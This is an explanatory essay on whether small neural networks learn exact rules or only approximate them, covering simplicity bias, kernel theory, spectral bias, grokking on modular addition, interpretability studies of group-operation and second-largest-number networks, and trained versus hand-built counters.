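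A function that is wrong on only one of the 128 inputs has a 50% chance of fitting a training set made up of a random half of them. If it fits and is also simpler than the target, the bias towards simpler functions favours it, and a network that learns it scores 63 out of 64 on the held-out inputs with the wrong rule.

### Simple by which measure?

Whether a rule counts as simple depends on the measure. *Parity*, which is whether an odd number of the inputs are 1, is simple when measured by code length because it takes one line to compute. But it is complex when measured by *sensitivity*, another common measure, which adds up the chance that flipping each input changes the answer. Flipping any input changes parity, so parity on 20 bits has a sensitivity of 20, the maximum, while a function that copies one bit scores 1. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) writes the inputs as 1 and −1, so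 that any function is a sum of products of inputs, and counts functions with short products as simple. Parity is a single product of all the inputs, so it is as complex as possible by this measure too. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several measures broadly agree but differ in the regularities they pick up, and they left open which one best suits real problems.

The strength of the bias also depends on the design of the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it to the function max(0, z) and describes a search for a better replacement for each task. For images, the search produced almost the same function. For tables of data and for the algorithmic tasks on which researchers study grokking, it produced functions that favour more complex solutions. So the usual bias may be a poor match for tasks that have a short exact rule.

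Noise in the inputs can make the true rule score worse than a constant answer on held-out data with the same noise. Suppose all eight combinations of three bits are equally likely and the rule is "answer yes only if all three bits are 1", but each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped after the label is assigned. When a learner sees 111, the chance that the original bits were also 111 is 0.7³, or 34%, so the better guess is no. The best policy is therefore to answer no every time, which is right 87.5% of the time. The true rule, applied to the flipped bits, is right 83.6% of the time.

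In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in transformers. They trained the networks on inputs with randomly flipped bits but correct labels, then tested them on clean inputs. The transformers did well on majority votes among an odd number of bits and often succeeded on parity. For both functions, the true rule is also the best predictor from noisy bits. On 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, the transformers typically failed on clean inputs, although their accuracy on held-out noisy data was close to the best possible.

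Here the data usually favours a simpler function, so the failures don't show that simplicity bias caused them. Peters and colleagues therefore built a case in which the true rule and a much less sensitive rival predict noisy data almost equally well. The transformers moved towards the rival. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, some transformers learned the true rule, but only within a narrow range of settings for that term. This is fairly direct evidence that a preference for simplicity can keep a network from learning the rule, although the case was artificial and had heavy noise, which natural data may not have.

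### Wide networks as gap-fillers

The best-developed theory supporting the approximation view concerns very wide networks. In one standard set-up, the more neurons each layer has, the less each weight changes during training, but these small changes still add up to a large change in the output. In the limit of infinite width, the output is effectively a linear function of the weights, and researchers can solve the whole course of training with pen and paper. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the consequences.

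For two inputs x and x′, take each weight, multiply its effect on the output at x by its effect at x′, and add up the results. This sum, K(x, x′), is the *neural tangent kernel*, and it measures how similar the two inputs are to the network. After training on inputs x₁ to xₙ with squared error as the loss, the output for a new input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ),

where f₀ is the output before training and training determines the numbers a₁ to aₙ. Domingos's formula has a similar form for any network trained by gradient descent, but there the similarities can change as the network learns. In the infinite-width limit, the network's design fixes them in advance.

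This is interpolation in a precise sense, but it can still produce an exact solution. The smallest network for "is x larger than y?" has one weight for x and one for y, and is linear in its weights. Its kernel, xx′ + yy′, never changes, yet the network can answer correctly for every pair. The outcome depends on whether the rule is simple in terms of the kernel. If it isn't, the network may need a huge number of examples.

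Ordinary networks can also leave this regime, and changing a single number is sometimes enough to make them do so. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns from labels supplied by a network of three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights had to move a long way to fit the labels, and its neurons lined up with the directions of the original three. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved and the network did not pick up the three neurons that made up the labelling function.

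Simon and colleagues consider the fixed kernel unrealistic for most networks because it rules out learning new features and therefore often overestimates how much data a network needs. They note some evidence that it is more realistic when developers fine-tune a language model that has already learned its features.

### Slow patterns before fast ones

*Spectral bias* is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), two groups reported it at about the same time, and kernel theory later explained it for some network designs. In a demonstration in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), a network trained on a sum of ten waves of equal height, with frequencies from 5 to 50, fits the low-frequency waves first.

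In the kernel picture, the error splits into components, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If the rate for a fast wave is 100 times lower than for a slow one, the fast wave takes 100 times as long to learn. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) adds that the fast part of the error often remains after the loss has practically stopped falling. Ending training at that point gives a smoothed version of the target. A sharp step from 0 to 1 needs fast waves as well as slow ones, so smoothing causes errors near the decision boundary.

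The tendency has exceptions. *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (2025) shows that frequency alone doesn't determine what a network learns first. Casper's transformer did better on the fast-changing bars than on the slowly bending curves, but it isn't clearly an exception. The theory treats inputs as points on a line, whereas this transformer received every number as a separate symbol, so "fast" and "slow" have no meaning for its inputs until training has given the symbols positions in the embedding.

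Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found a related order of learning without using frequencies. They trained networks on two-way classification tasks, such as telling animals from objects in small photographs, and compared them during training with a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a single flat boundary. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for most of what the network got right. On one photograph task, it accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels at the point where the two performed equally well. A random classifier of the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The network then learned more complex patterns while keeping what the linear classifier had captured.

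This finding fits either expectation, since a network on its way to the exact rule could also pass through simpler functions first. One of their illustrations shows how much the result depends on when training ends. The true boundary was a wavy line, and 10% of the labels were wrong. The network's boundary began almost straight, grew more complex until it followed the wave closely, and then moved away from the rule as it bent around individual wrong labels.

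### A round boundary made of straight pieces

A network that uses max(0, z) has a decision boundary made of flat pieces, so it can't reproduce a circle exactly. Suppose the rule is whether a point lies inside a circle, and the network's boundary is a regular polygon with N corners on that circle. The polygon covers a share (N/2π) × sin(2π/N) of the circle's area. With 16 sides it misses 2.55%, and with 64 sides 0.16%. Four times as many sides cut the error about sixteenfold, but some error remains with any finite number of sides.

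On a grid of whole numbers, however, a boundary like this can be exactly right. For the rule x² + y² ≤ 25, twelve grid points lie on the circle itself, including (5, 0), (4, 3) and (3, 4), and they form the corners of a 12-sided polygon. The polygon misses 5.8% of the circle's area, but the missing slivers contain no grid points, so the polygon includes all 81 grid points that satisfy the rule and no others.

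Twelve neurons can compute this. For the edge between (5, 0) and (4, 3), one neuron computes max(0, 3x + y − 15), which is zero on the inner side of that edge and positive beyond it. The network outputs yes when all twelve neurons give zero. This solution is exact for whole numbers and involves no squaring.

A finer grid would reveal the difference. The point (4.5, 2) is inside the circle because 4.5² + 2² is 24.25, which is less than 25. But 3 × 4.5 + 2 − 15 is 0.5, so the network classifies it as outside. A network can therefore agree with the rule on every input in a finite set while only approximating the formula.

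### How error should fall with more data

The theories differ most usefully in what they predict when the training set grows. If n examples are scattered at random in a d-dimensional box, the typical distance between neighbours is about n^(−1/d). A method that copies or blends nearby answers goes wrong mainly within that distance of the boundary where the correct answer changes. The share of the box that close to the boundary is proportional to the distance, so the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). Halving the error takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten.

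Fitting straight pieces to a smooth curve reduces the error faster. In two dimensions, N pieces miss the curve by an amount proportional to 1/N², as with the polygons. Only its share of the n examples determines each piece's position, which leaves an uncertainty of about N/n. The total error is smallest when N grows as n^(1/3), and it then shrinks as n^(−2/3) but never reaches zero.

Suppose a learner checks every 100-bit program and returns one that fits the data. A program that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, an expression that Mingard and colleagues also use. There are 2^100 programs, so the chance that any program with an error of ε or more fits all n examples is at most 2^100 × (1 − ε)^n. This bound falls below 1% once n reaches about 74/ε, regardless of the number of dimensions. If the rule is among these programs and every wrong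 one errs on at least 1% of inputs, about 7,400 examples give at least a 99% chance of eliminating all the wrong ones.

The table compares these learners. It assumes that the three approximating methods start with an error of 10% at 1,000 examples.

| Training examples | Gap-filling, 2 dimensions | Gap-filling, 10 dimensions | Straight pieces, 2 dimensions | Search through 100-bit programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
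| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | at most 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 6.3% | 0.46% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 5.0% | 0.10% | 0 |

This lets researchers test a network without looking inside it. They can train the same architecture on larger and larger data sets and plot error against data set size on log-log axes. Interpolation gives a straight line with a slope of −1/d, while finding the rule makes the error plunge toward zero. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two, because both curves can pass through the same point.

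On a finite grid, the contrast is clearest when very few pairs are missing from the training data. In the row-by-row calculation for Casper's rule, a learner that sees a share q of all pairs makes about (1 − q)/(q(2 − q)) errors for each change of label. With 90 changes, that comes to 60 errors when q is one half and about 9 when q is 90%. But the number of held-out pairs also falls, from about 6,400 to about 1,300, so the error rate among them only drops from 0.94% to 0.71%, and it can't fall much further. Even if a single pair is missing from a row, a learner of this kind has only a 50% chance of labelling it correctly when it is next to a cut-off, whereas a network that had learned the formula would get it right.

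The drop in error may come very late if some wrong rule is nearly right, as with the two comparison rules that differ only on ties. Averaging over training runs can also hide a drop. If 8 runs in 80 find the rule, as in one of Gray's experiments, the average shows a modest improvement that no single run made. A steep slope doesn't prove that a network has found the rule, either. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks which learn features can need far fewer examples than fixed kernels when only a few directions in the input matter. Such a network may have a steep slope because it is interpolating in, say, two dimensions when the data have 100.

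Even zero error identifies only the function. Goldstein's hand-built table of cut-offs makes no errors, and neither does the 12-sided polygon on whole numbers.

### Where real training departs from the theorems

The simplicity results are for networks with random weights. To extend them to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training is almost equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the data perfectly. Mingard and colleagues cite a separate comparison in which this held as a first approximation. In their own experiments, they examined each network as soon as it fitted every training example. Casper's transformer never fitted all of its training examples, so the assumption supports no definite conclusion about it.

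The error curves are derived for random, independent, correctly labelled examples and for test inputs from the same distribution. Real data sets contain near-duplicates, clusters and wrong labels. If half the examples are near-copies of the other half, a model that interpolates between examples effectively has only about half as much data as the formula assumes.

A more serious problem is that no real training procedure searches through 100-bit programs. Suppose the rule is the parity of 4 unknown bits out of 20. There are only 4,845 ways to choose the four bits, and any two choices disagree on half of all inputs, so 19 random examples identify the right one with a probability of about 99%. A computer can try every choice almost instantly. Yet Peters and colleagues note that LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, generally fail at such tasks once there are more than 20 bits, even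 with clean data.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews why parity is hard for networks to learn. Parity doesn't break down into simpler correlations that a network could learn first. A network that has found three of the four bits still predicts no better than chance, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that it is getting closer. Any method that learns only from averages over the data provably needs exponentially many of them for the hardest parities. Gray's rule was also a parity, but of only three neighbouring cells. For larger parities, a network may not find the rule even when the rule is short and there is plenty of data.

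## Small networks that get every answer right

Training can miss a short rule such as a large parity, but on some tasks it produces a network that gets every input right. The clearest cases come from modular arithmetic. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables, a task they compared to solving a sudoku. A table for division modulo 97 has a row and a column for each number and the result in each cell. They trained each network on some of the cells and tested it on the rest. As in Casper's task, every number was a separate symbol.

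In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table and fitted those cells in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. They named this late rise grokking. If the run had stopped at step 10,000, the network would have appeared to have only memorised its examples.

Power and colleagues found that, over a range of training-set sizes, final accuracy stayed at 100% and only the training time changed. This also looks more like finding a rule than interpolating, because interpolation should get gradually less accurate as examples become scarcer. On one task, when the network saw 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less added 40–50% to the typical training time, so going from 30% to 25% made training roughly five to eight times longer.

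### Numbers on circles

Grokking showed that the networks had found something general, but not what it was. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified it for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the same grid that Casper used for the invented rule. Copying from similar examples is little help here, because changing one number in a sum always changes the answer. The only similar example with the right answer is the same sum in reverse order, which is in the training set only 30% of the time.

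After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100%, and the final loss implies that the finished network made no mistakes. The loss on one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If the network gets a pair wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss on the pair is at least 0.69. One mistake among the roughly 8,900 held-out pairs would therefore raise the average loss to at least about 0.00008, but Nanda and colleagues report an average of 0.00000024.

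The network's embedding places the numbers around several circles. On the circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next takes k/113 of a full turn. The attention heads and neurons then combine the positions of a and b using school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gives the position of a + b on each circle. Finally, each candidate answer c gets a score, which is the sum of

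cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the frequencies in use. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 after a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### The scores worked by hand

For 100 + 50 with the single frequency k = 1, the candidate c = 37 makes a + b − c equal to 113, which is exactly one turn, so its score is 1. The candidate c = 38 makes it 112, just short of a turn, so its score is 0.9985. The right answer's lead of 0.0015 is enough if the cosines are exact, because no other candidate reaches 1, but a network that computes them only roughly could easily pick a wrong answer.

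Adding a second frequency, k = 10, makes the lead much larger:

| Candidate c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 38 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 1.848 |
| 48 | 0.819 | 0.986 | 1.805 |
| 71 | −0.314 | 0.998 | 0.684 |

With k = 10 alone, the right answer would also lead by only 0.0015, but its closest rival would be 71, which scores far lower than the right answer with k = 1. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives the right answer a lead of about 0.15, a hundred times larger. With the network's own five frequencies, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its closest rival about 2.6.

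The network uses approximate trigonometry with real numbers, whereas a programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network still gets every answer right because it picks the highest-scoring of 113 candidates, and the errors in the scores are too small to change which one that is. Like Goldstein's hand-built table, it gives exact answers without following the code that produced the labels, but unlike the table, it does so through inexact calculations.

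### Tests of the account

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of the addition network by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they replaced the scores with the cosine formula, fitting only the weight of each frequency, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. What the explanation leaves out therefore seems to be mostly noise. By contrast, each simplified version of Casper's transformer changed more than a hundred answers.

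*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the layer of neurons, which can only add and apply max(0, z), produces the required waves. The paper describes the layer as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up its height at many points.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the method during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circular method developed gradually, while performance on held-out pairs hardly changed. Only then did accuracy jump, as *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed the memorised answers.

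*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which wrong labels in the training data kept networks from generalising. The networks' weights still formed waves, with offsets related in the way that addition requires. Idealised networks built from those offsets scored 95.8%, while the originals scored 0.40%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. That may be too strong, because the researchers supplied the clean waves and took only the offsets from the trained networks. But the result shows that a network can get almost every answer wrong while its weights contain much of what a correct solution needs.

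### Many exact solutions, or one?

Circles are common in networks trained on modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports similar waves in networks that read their inputs one at a time. Networks can use their circles in different ways, such as the Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues found, and the Pizza method.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much attention could depend on the input. As this freedom increased, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions and still got every held-out answer right. The circular solution,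 though the best understood, was therefore not the usual one in these experiments.

Changing how the weights are updated may matter less. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares several learning rules on addition modulo 31. On the measure it uses, Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.17 for a Pizza network and 0.85 for a Clock network. Every run scored between 0.976 and 0.990, on the Clock side, but one rule produced networks that relied on more frequencies than usual.

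In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues propose that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a number that leaves 10 when divided by 13 could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10.

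This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down approximately. In the worked example, k = 1 favours 37 and its neighbours 36 and 38, while k = 10 favours 37 along with 3 and 71, so 37 is the only answer favoured by both.

The scheme is loose enough to cover a wide range of networks, so it is less informative about any one of them. But it makes a falsifiable prediction that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for 113 numbers, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4 over every rival. For a million numbers, twelve frequencies are enough for a lead above 1.2. The counts in their trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. They also found that solutions with one frequency are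 possible but rare, which is consistent with the tiny lead in the worked example. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that Clock and Pizza networks compute the same geometric map through different intermediate steps.

### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers have found it harder to agree about a slightly more complex task. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to name that single shuffle. As with the addition network, anyone can check its answers for all 14,400 pairs.

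In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with each candidate's matrix. The circular method for addition is the special case where the matrices are rotations. In their main network, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%. Across 50 training runs, the networks differed in which families they used and how many.

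In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are just 1 and −1. They concluded that the network works by elimination. Suppose a neuron checks whether the first card ends up in fifth place. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position to fifth place. The first card ends up fifth exactly when these two positions are the same. The neuron adds the number for one position to the negative of the number for the other, so a total of zero means the positions match, and any other total rules out fifth place for that card. Twenty-five checks of this kind, one for each card and place, identify the combined shuffle.

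A neuron that applies max(0, z) misses every mismatch with a negative total, so the network needs extra neurons to catch those. Stander and colleagues therefore expected replacing max(0, z) with the absolute value of z to help. In 128 trained networks, this change brought accuracy to 100% and cut the average loss more than a millionfold. Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits elimination, but the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

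Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed and that partly reconciles their explanations. The matrices do matter, but they act by rearranging a small set of vectors stored in the weights. Wu and colleagues also introduced a stricter test for this task, turning each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. A good explanation should make this faster than trying every input. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks and ran three times faster than trying every input. Programs based on the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. After three groups had worked on the problem for most of two years, the explanation was probably still incomplete for the other 55% of networks, although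 checking that a small network is always right takes seconds.

### Symbols without fixed meanings

All these networks can store facts about each number or shuffle in its embedding. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) prevented this by using letters whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next. The researchers gave a four-layer transformer sequences of up to 200 facts, such as "kb = i", and asked it to complete another fact. The letters stood for elements of small groups, which are sets with an operation like modular addition or combining shuffles.

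Given enough facts, the network was nearly perfect, even on groups it had never seen and on questions whose answer it could not copy. Todd and colleagues identified a set of partial rules that it used instead of circles. If "ba" appeared with an answer, the network copied that answer for "ab". If one letter had left another unchanged, the network treated the first as the element that changes nothing, like zero in addition. It also tracked which letters belonged together and ruled out those that couldn't be the answer.

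These rules are heuristics in the sense used earlier. Copying, for example, can give the wrong answer because ab and ba differ in some groups, but the attention head responsible for it promotes the letter it finds more than 97% of the time, whether or not that letter is correct. The network was also weak at chaining facts together, with about 60% accuracy on questions designed to require it. When Todd and colleagues tested it on operations that need not obey any of the group laws, its performance collapsed. A network can therefore get nearly every answer right on an exact mathematical task by combining partial rules, and its success on new groups doesn't show that it has learned everything that defines a group.

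### What makes these tasks favourable

These networks, like Casper's, can't accept numbers outside their finite tables, so getting every answer right is a weaker achievement than learning a method for adding numbers of any size.

Symmetry probably matters more. In modular addition, raising a by one and lowering b by one leaves the answer unchanged everywhere in the table, so each training example carries information about every region. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses such symmetries to predict the shape of a network's embedding. Multiplication modulo a prime, for instance, should also give a circle, but with the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then repeat. Multiplying two numbers corresponds to adding their positions in this list. Since 2 is second and 6 is third, their product is the fifth entry,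 5, which is correct because 12 is 5 more than 7. The network sees only arbitrary symbols, so multiplication is the same task as addition with the labels rearranged.

Training conditions matter too. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other restraint on the network, yet Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including the length of training and the randomness in each step, so weight decay seems to help a lot but not to be strictly required.

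Grokking alone doesn't show that a network has found an exact rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no hidden algorithm to discover. The evidence that the addition network learned a rule comes from its perfect answers and the tests of its inner workings.

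It is also not settled why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training won't necessarily find a method just because it can solve the task, and that an earlier analysis assumed the waves from the start. It tries instead to derive them from the statistics of the training data. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights happen to favour some features, which then come to dominate.

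Without a general answer, success on symmetric tables is weak evidence about other tasks, and Power and colleagues' own results were mixed. Their networks learned an operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, so a network can learn a table that doesn't follow one clean pattern throughout. But when trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training examples, even with 95% of the table to learn from. That formula is about as short as the others, so having a short formula was not enough to make a table learnable in these runs. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, a tenth as long as the division run, and longer training might have changed the outcome.

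Casper's rule has no comparable symmetry, since knowing the labels in row 36 barely helps predict those in row 37. This could explain why a similar transformer, trained on more of the same grid, still made mistakes. But Casper's training run also ended early, so the explanation isn't proven.

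## Small networks compared with hand-built perfect ones

A trained network may make mistakes because it is too small to represent the rule. Goldstein's hand-built transformer ruled out this explanation for Casper's rule, and researchers have made similar comparisons on other tasks. They can also start training from perfect weights and see whether the network stays there.

### The smaller of two numbers

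In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, released a collection of tiny trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* focuses on one family, recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. They take in one number at a time and carry a short list of values, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next.

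The smallest of them has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC gives a version with hand-set weights, all of them 1 or −1, which works as follows:

1. After reading x₀, the hidden state holds max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀). One of these is always zero, and the first minus the second is x₀.
2. When x₁ arrives, the network subtracts that difference from it to get x₁ − x₀, and also computes the reverse, x₀ − x₁. It replaces whichever is negative with zero.
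3. The score for the first position is the first value minus the second, which is x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is the reverse, x₀ − x₁.

The network picks the position with the higher score. For 0.3 and 1.1, the hidden state goes from (0.3, 0) to (0.8, 0) and the scores are 0.8 and −0.8, so the network correctly picks the first position. It answers correctly for every pair that isn't an exact tie.

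The trained network's weights have the same signs as the hand-built network's but different sizes. The trained network's second score minus its first is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which wedge of the plane the input falls in. In most wedges, a₀ and a₁ don't need to be equal. For instance, if x₀ is negative and x₁ is positive, the difference is negative whatever their sizes. They have to match only close to the line x₀ = x₁, where they are equal to about 1 part in 2,048.

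Suppose a₀ is 1 and a₁ is 1.0005. For the inputs 1.0002 and 1, the result is −0.0003 when it should be positive, so the network picks the wrong position. In the plane, its decision boundary is tilted from the true diagonal by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. This creates two slivers where the network is wrong, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. Together they take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π, or about 1 part in 13,000. ARC drew the inputs from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the network should err on about 1 pair in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate.

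This network has learned the right method with slightly wrong constants. Whether that counts as an exact solution depends on the inputs. On whole numbers from 0 to about 2,000, it would make no mistakes except on ties, because two different whole numbers in that range are never close enough to fall inside the slivers.

Removing the tilt would barely have lowered the training loss. ARC trained the network on *cross-entropy*, the same logarithmic loss as for the addition networks. In the example above, the network gives the right position a probability just under 50%, for a loss of 0.6933. Equal coefficients of 1 would raise the probability to just over 50%, which corrects the answer but lowers the loss only to 0.6930. Such inputs are also rare.

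### Three numbers and ten

The gap between training and hand-building is wider for longer sequences.

| Length of sequence | Weights in trained network | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.992% | 100% |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

The trained network gets about one in 67 sequences of three numbers wrong, while the hand-built one gets about one in 10,000 wrong. ARC found the better weights by studying the trained network, so training had come close to a good solution without reaching it.

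The comparison for ten numbers is less fair because the hand-built network is larger. It has 22 values in its hidden state and 726 weights, while the trained network has 16 values and 432 weights. The hand-built network therefore doesn't prove that 99% was possible with 432 weights. It also isn't perfect, and neither is the trained network.

ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons in the 432-weight network do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none was positive. A second holds how far the latest number is above that maximum, and a third holds how far it is below. After 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9, for example, the three hold 1.2, 0 and 0.3. The other two do the same as the third but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. This changes the maximum only if the omitted number was the largest, in which case the second-largest takes its place. ARC's hand-built network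 extends this idea to all ten positions.

Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built network. In the comments on ARC's *AlgZoo*, one reader found a formula that accounts for about 99% of the variation in the activity of four neurons. It uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared.

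Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input to zero except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the network can compare those two numbers, and that its mistakes come from traces left by the other eight. Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and that the output weights turn the angle it has reached into a position. A smaller correction separates sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. Removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, so no small group of neurons computes the answer alone.

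ARC considers a network explained only when someone can estimate its accuracy from its weights about as efficiently as by testing it, and nobody has reported doing that for this network. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton still described networks of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

### Adding ten-digit numbers

On some tasks, a trained network can match the accuracy of a hand-built one if it has more parameters. In 2026 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos ran a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, with separate rankings for hand-set and trained weights. By April the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both got all 10,000 random test sums right. Papailiopoulos says the hand-set networks can be smaller because their weights don't have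 to be ones that training can find.

The trained entries also depended heavily on their designers' choices. The 62-parameter network places the digits along a circular arc defined by only three adjustable numbers, and the designer of a 67-parameter network controlled how many training sums involved carrying. Other trained entries narrowly missed a perfect score, such as one with 305 parameters that scored 99.98%. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a network always adds correctly, since one that fails on 1 sum in 10,000 would pass such a test about 37% of the time.

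### A perfect counter and its trained rivals

Researchers have used *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by exact rules, to study more directly why training does not reach a perfect solution. One of the simplest contains every string with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network reads such a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol, including an end marker. Once the b's begin, only one next symbol is correct at each step, and a network that has counted the a's can always determine which one.

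Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built a perfect network for this language. It is a small LSTM, the older kind of sequence network that also did poorly on parity. One of its three memory values goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. The network was right on every string tested, up to 1,500 a's, and its construction works for any number of a's.

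They also trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best network was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and first failed at 73, where it predicted the end of the string one b too early. Over the whole test, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. Its memory acted as a rough, leaky counter.

The leak occurs because an LSTM multiplies its memory at each step by a number between 0 and 1, and exact counting needs that number to be 1. The multiplier is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which only approaches 1 as the weight w grows. With w = 10 it is 0.99995, so a stored count loses about 4% after 1,000 steps. Lan and colleagues set w to 127, which is large enough that a computer rounds the multiplier to exactly 1.

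Rounding can also spoil a hand-built network. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes a classic design that stores a stack of symbols in the digits of a single number. One version can in theory run any program, but each symbol removed from the stack makes the rounding error 40 times larger, and the network degrades after about eight removals.

### Why a perfect network can have the higher loss

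The perfect LSTM and the best trained one had the same average training loss, 0.358. Another trained network had a slightly lower loss, 0.357, but followed the rule less well, with an accuracy of only 65%.

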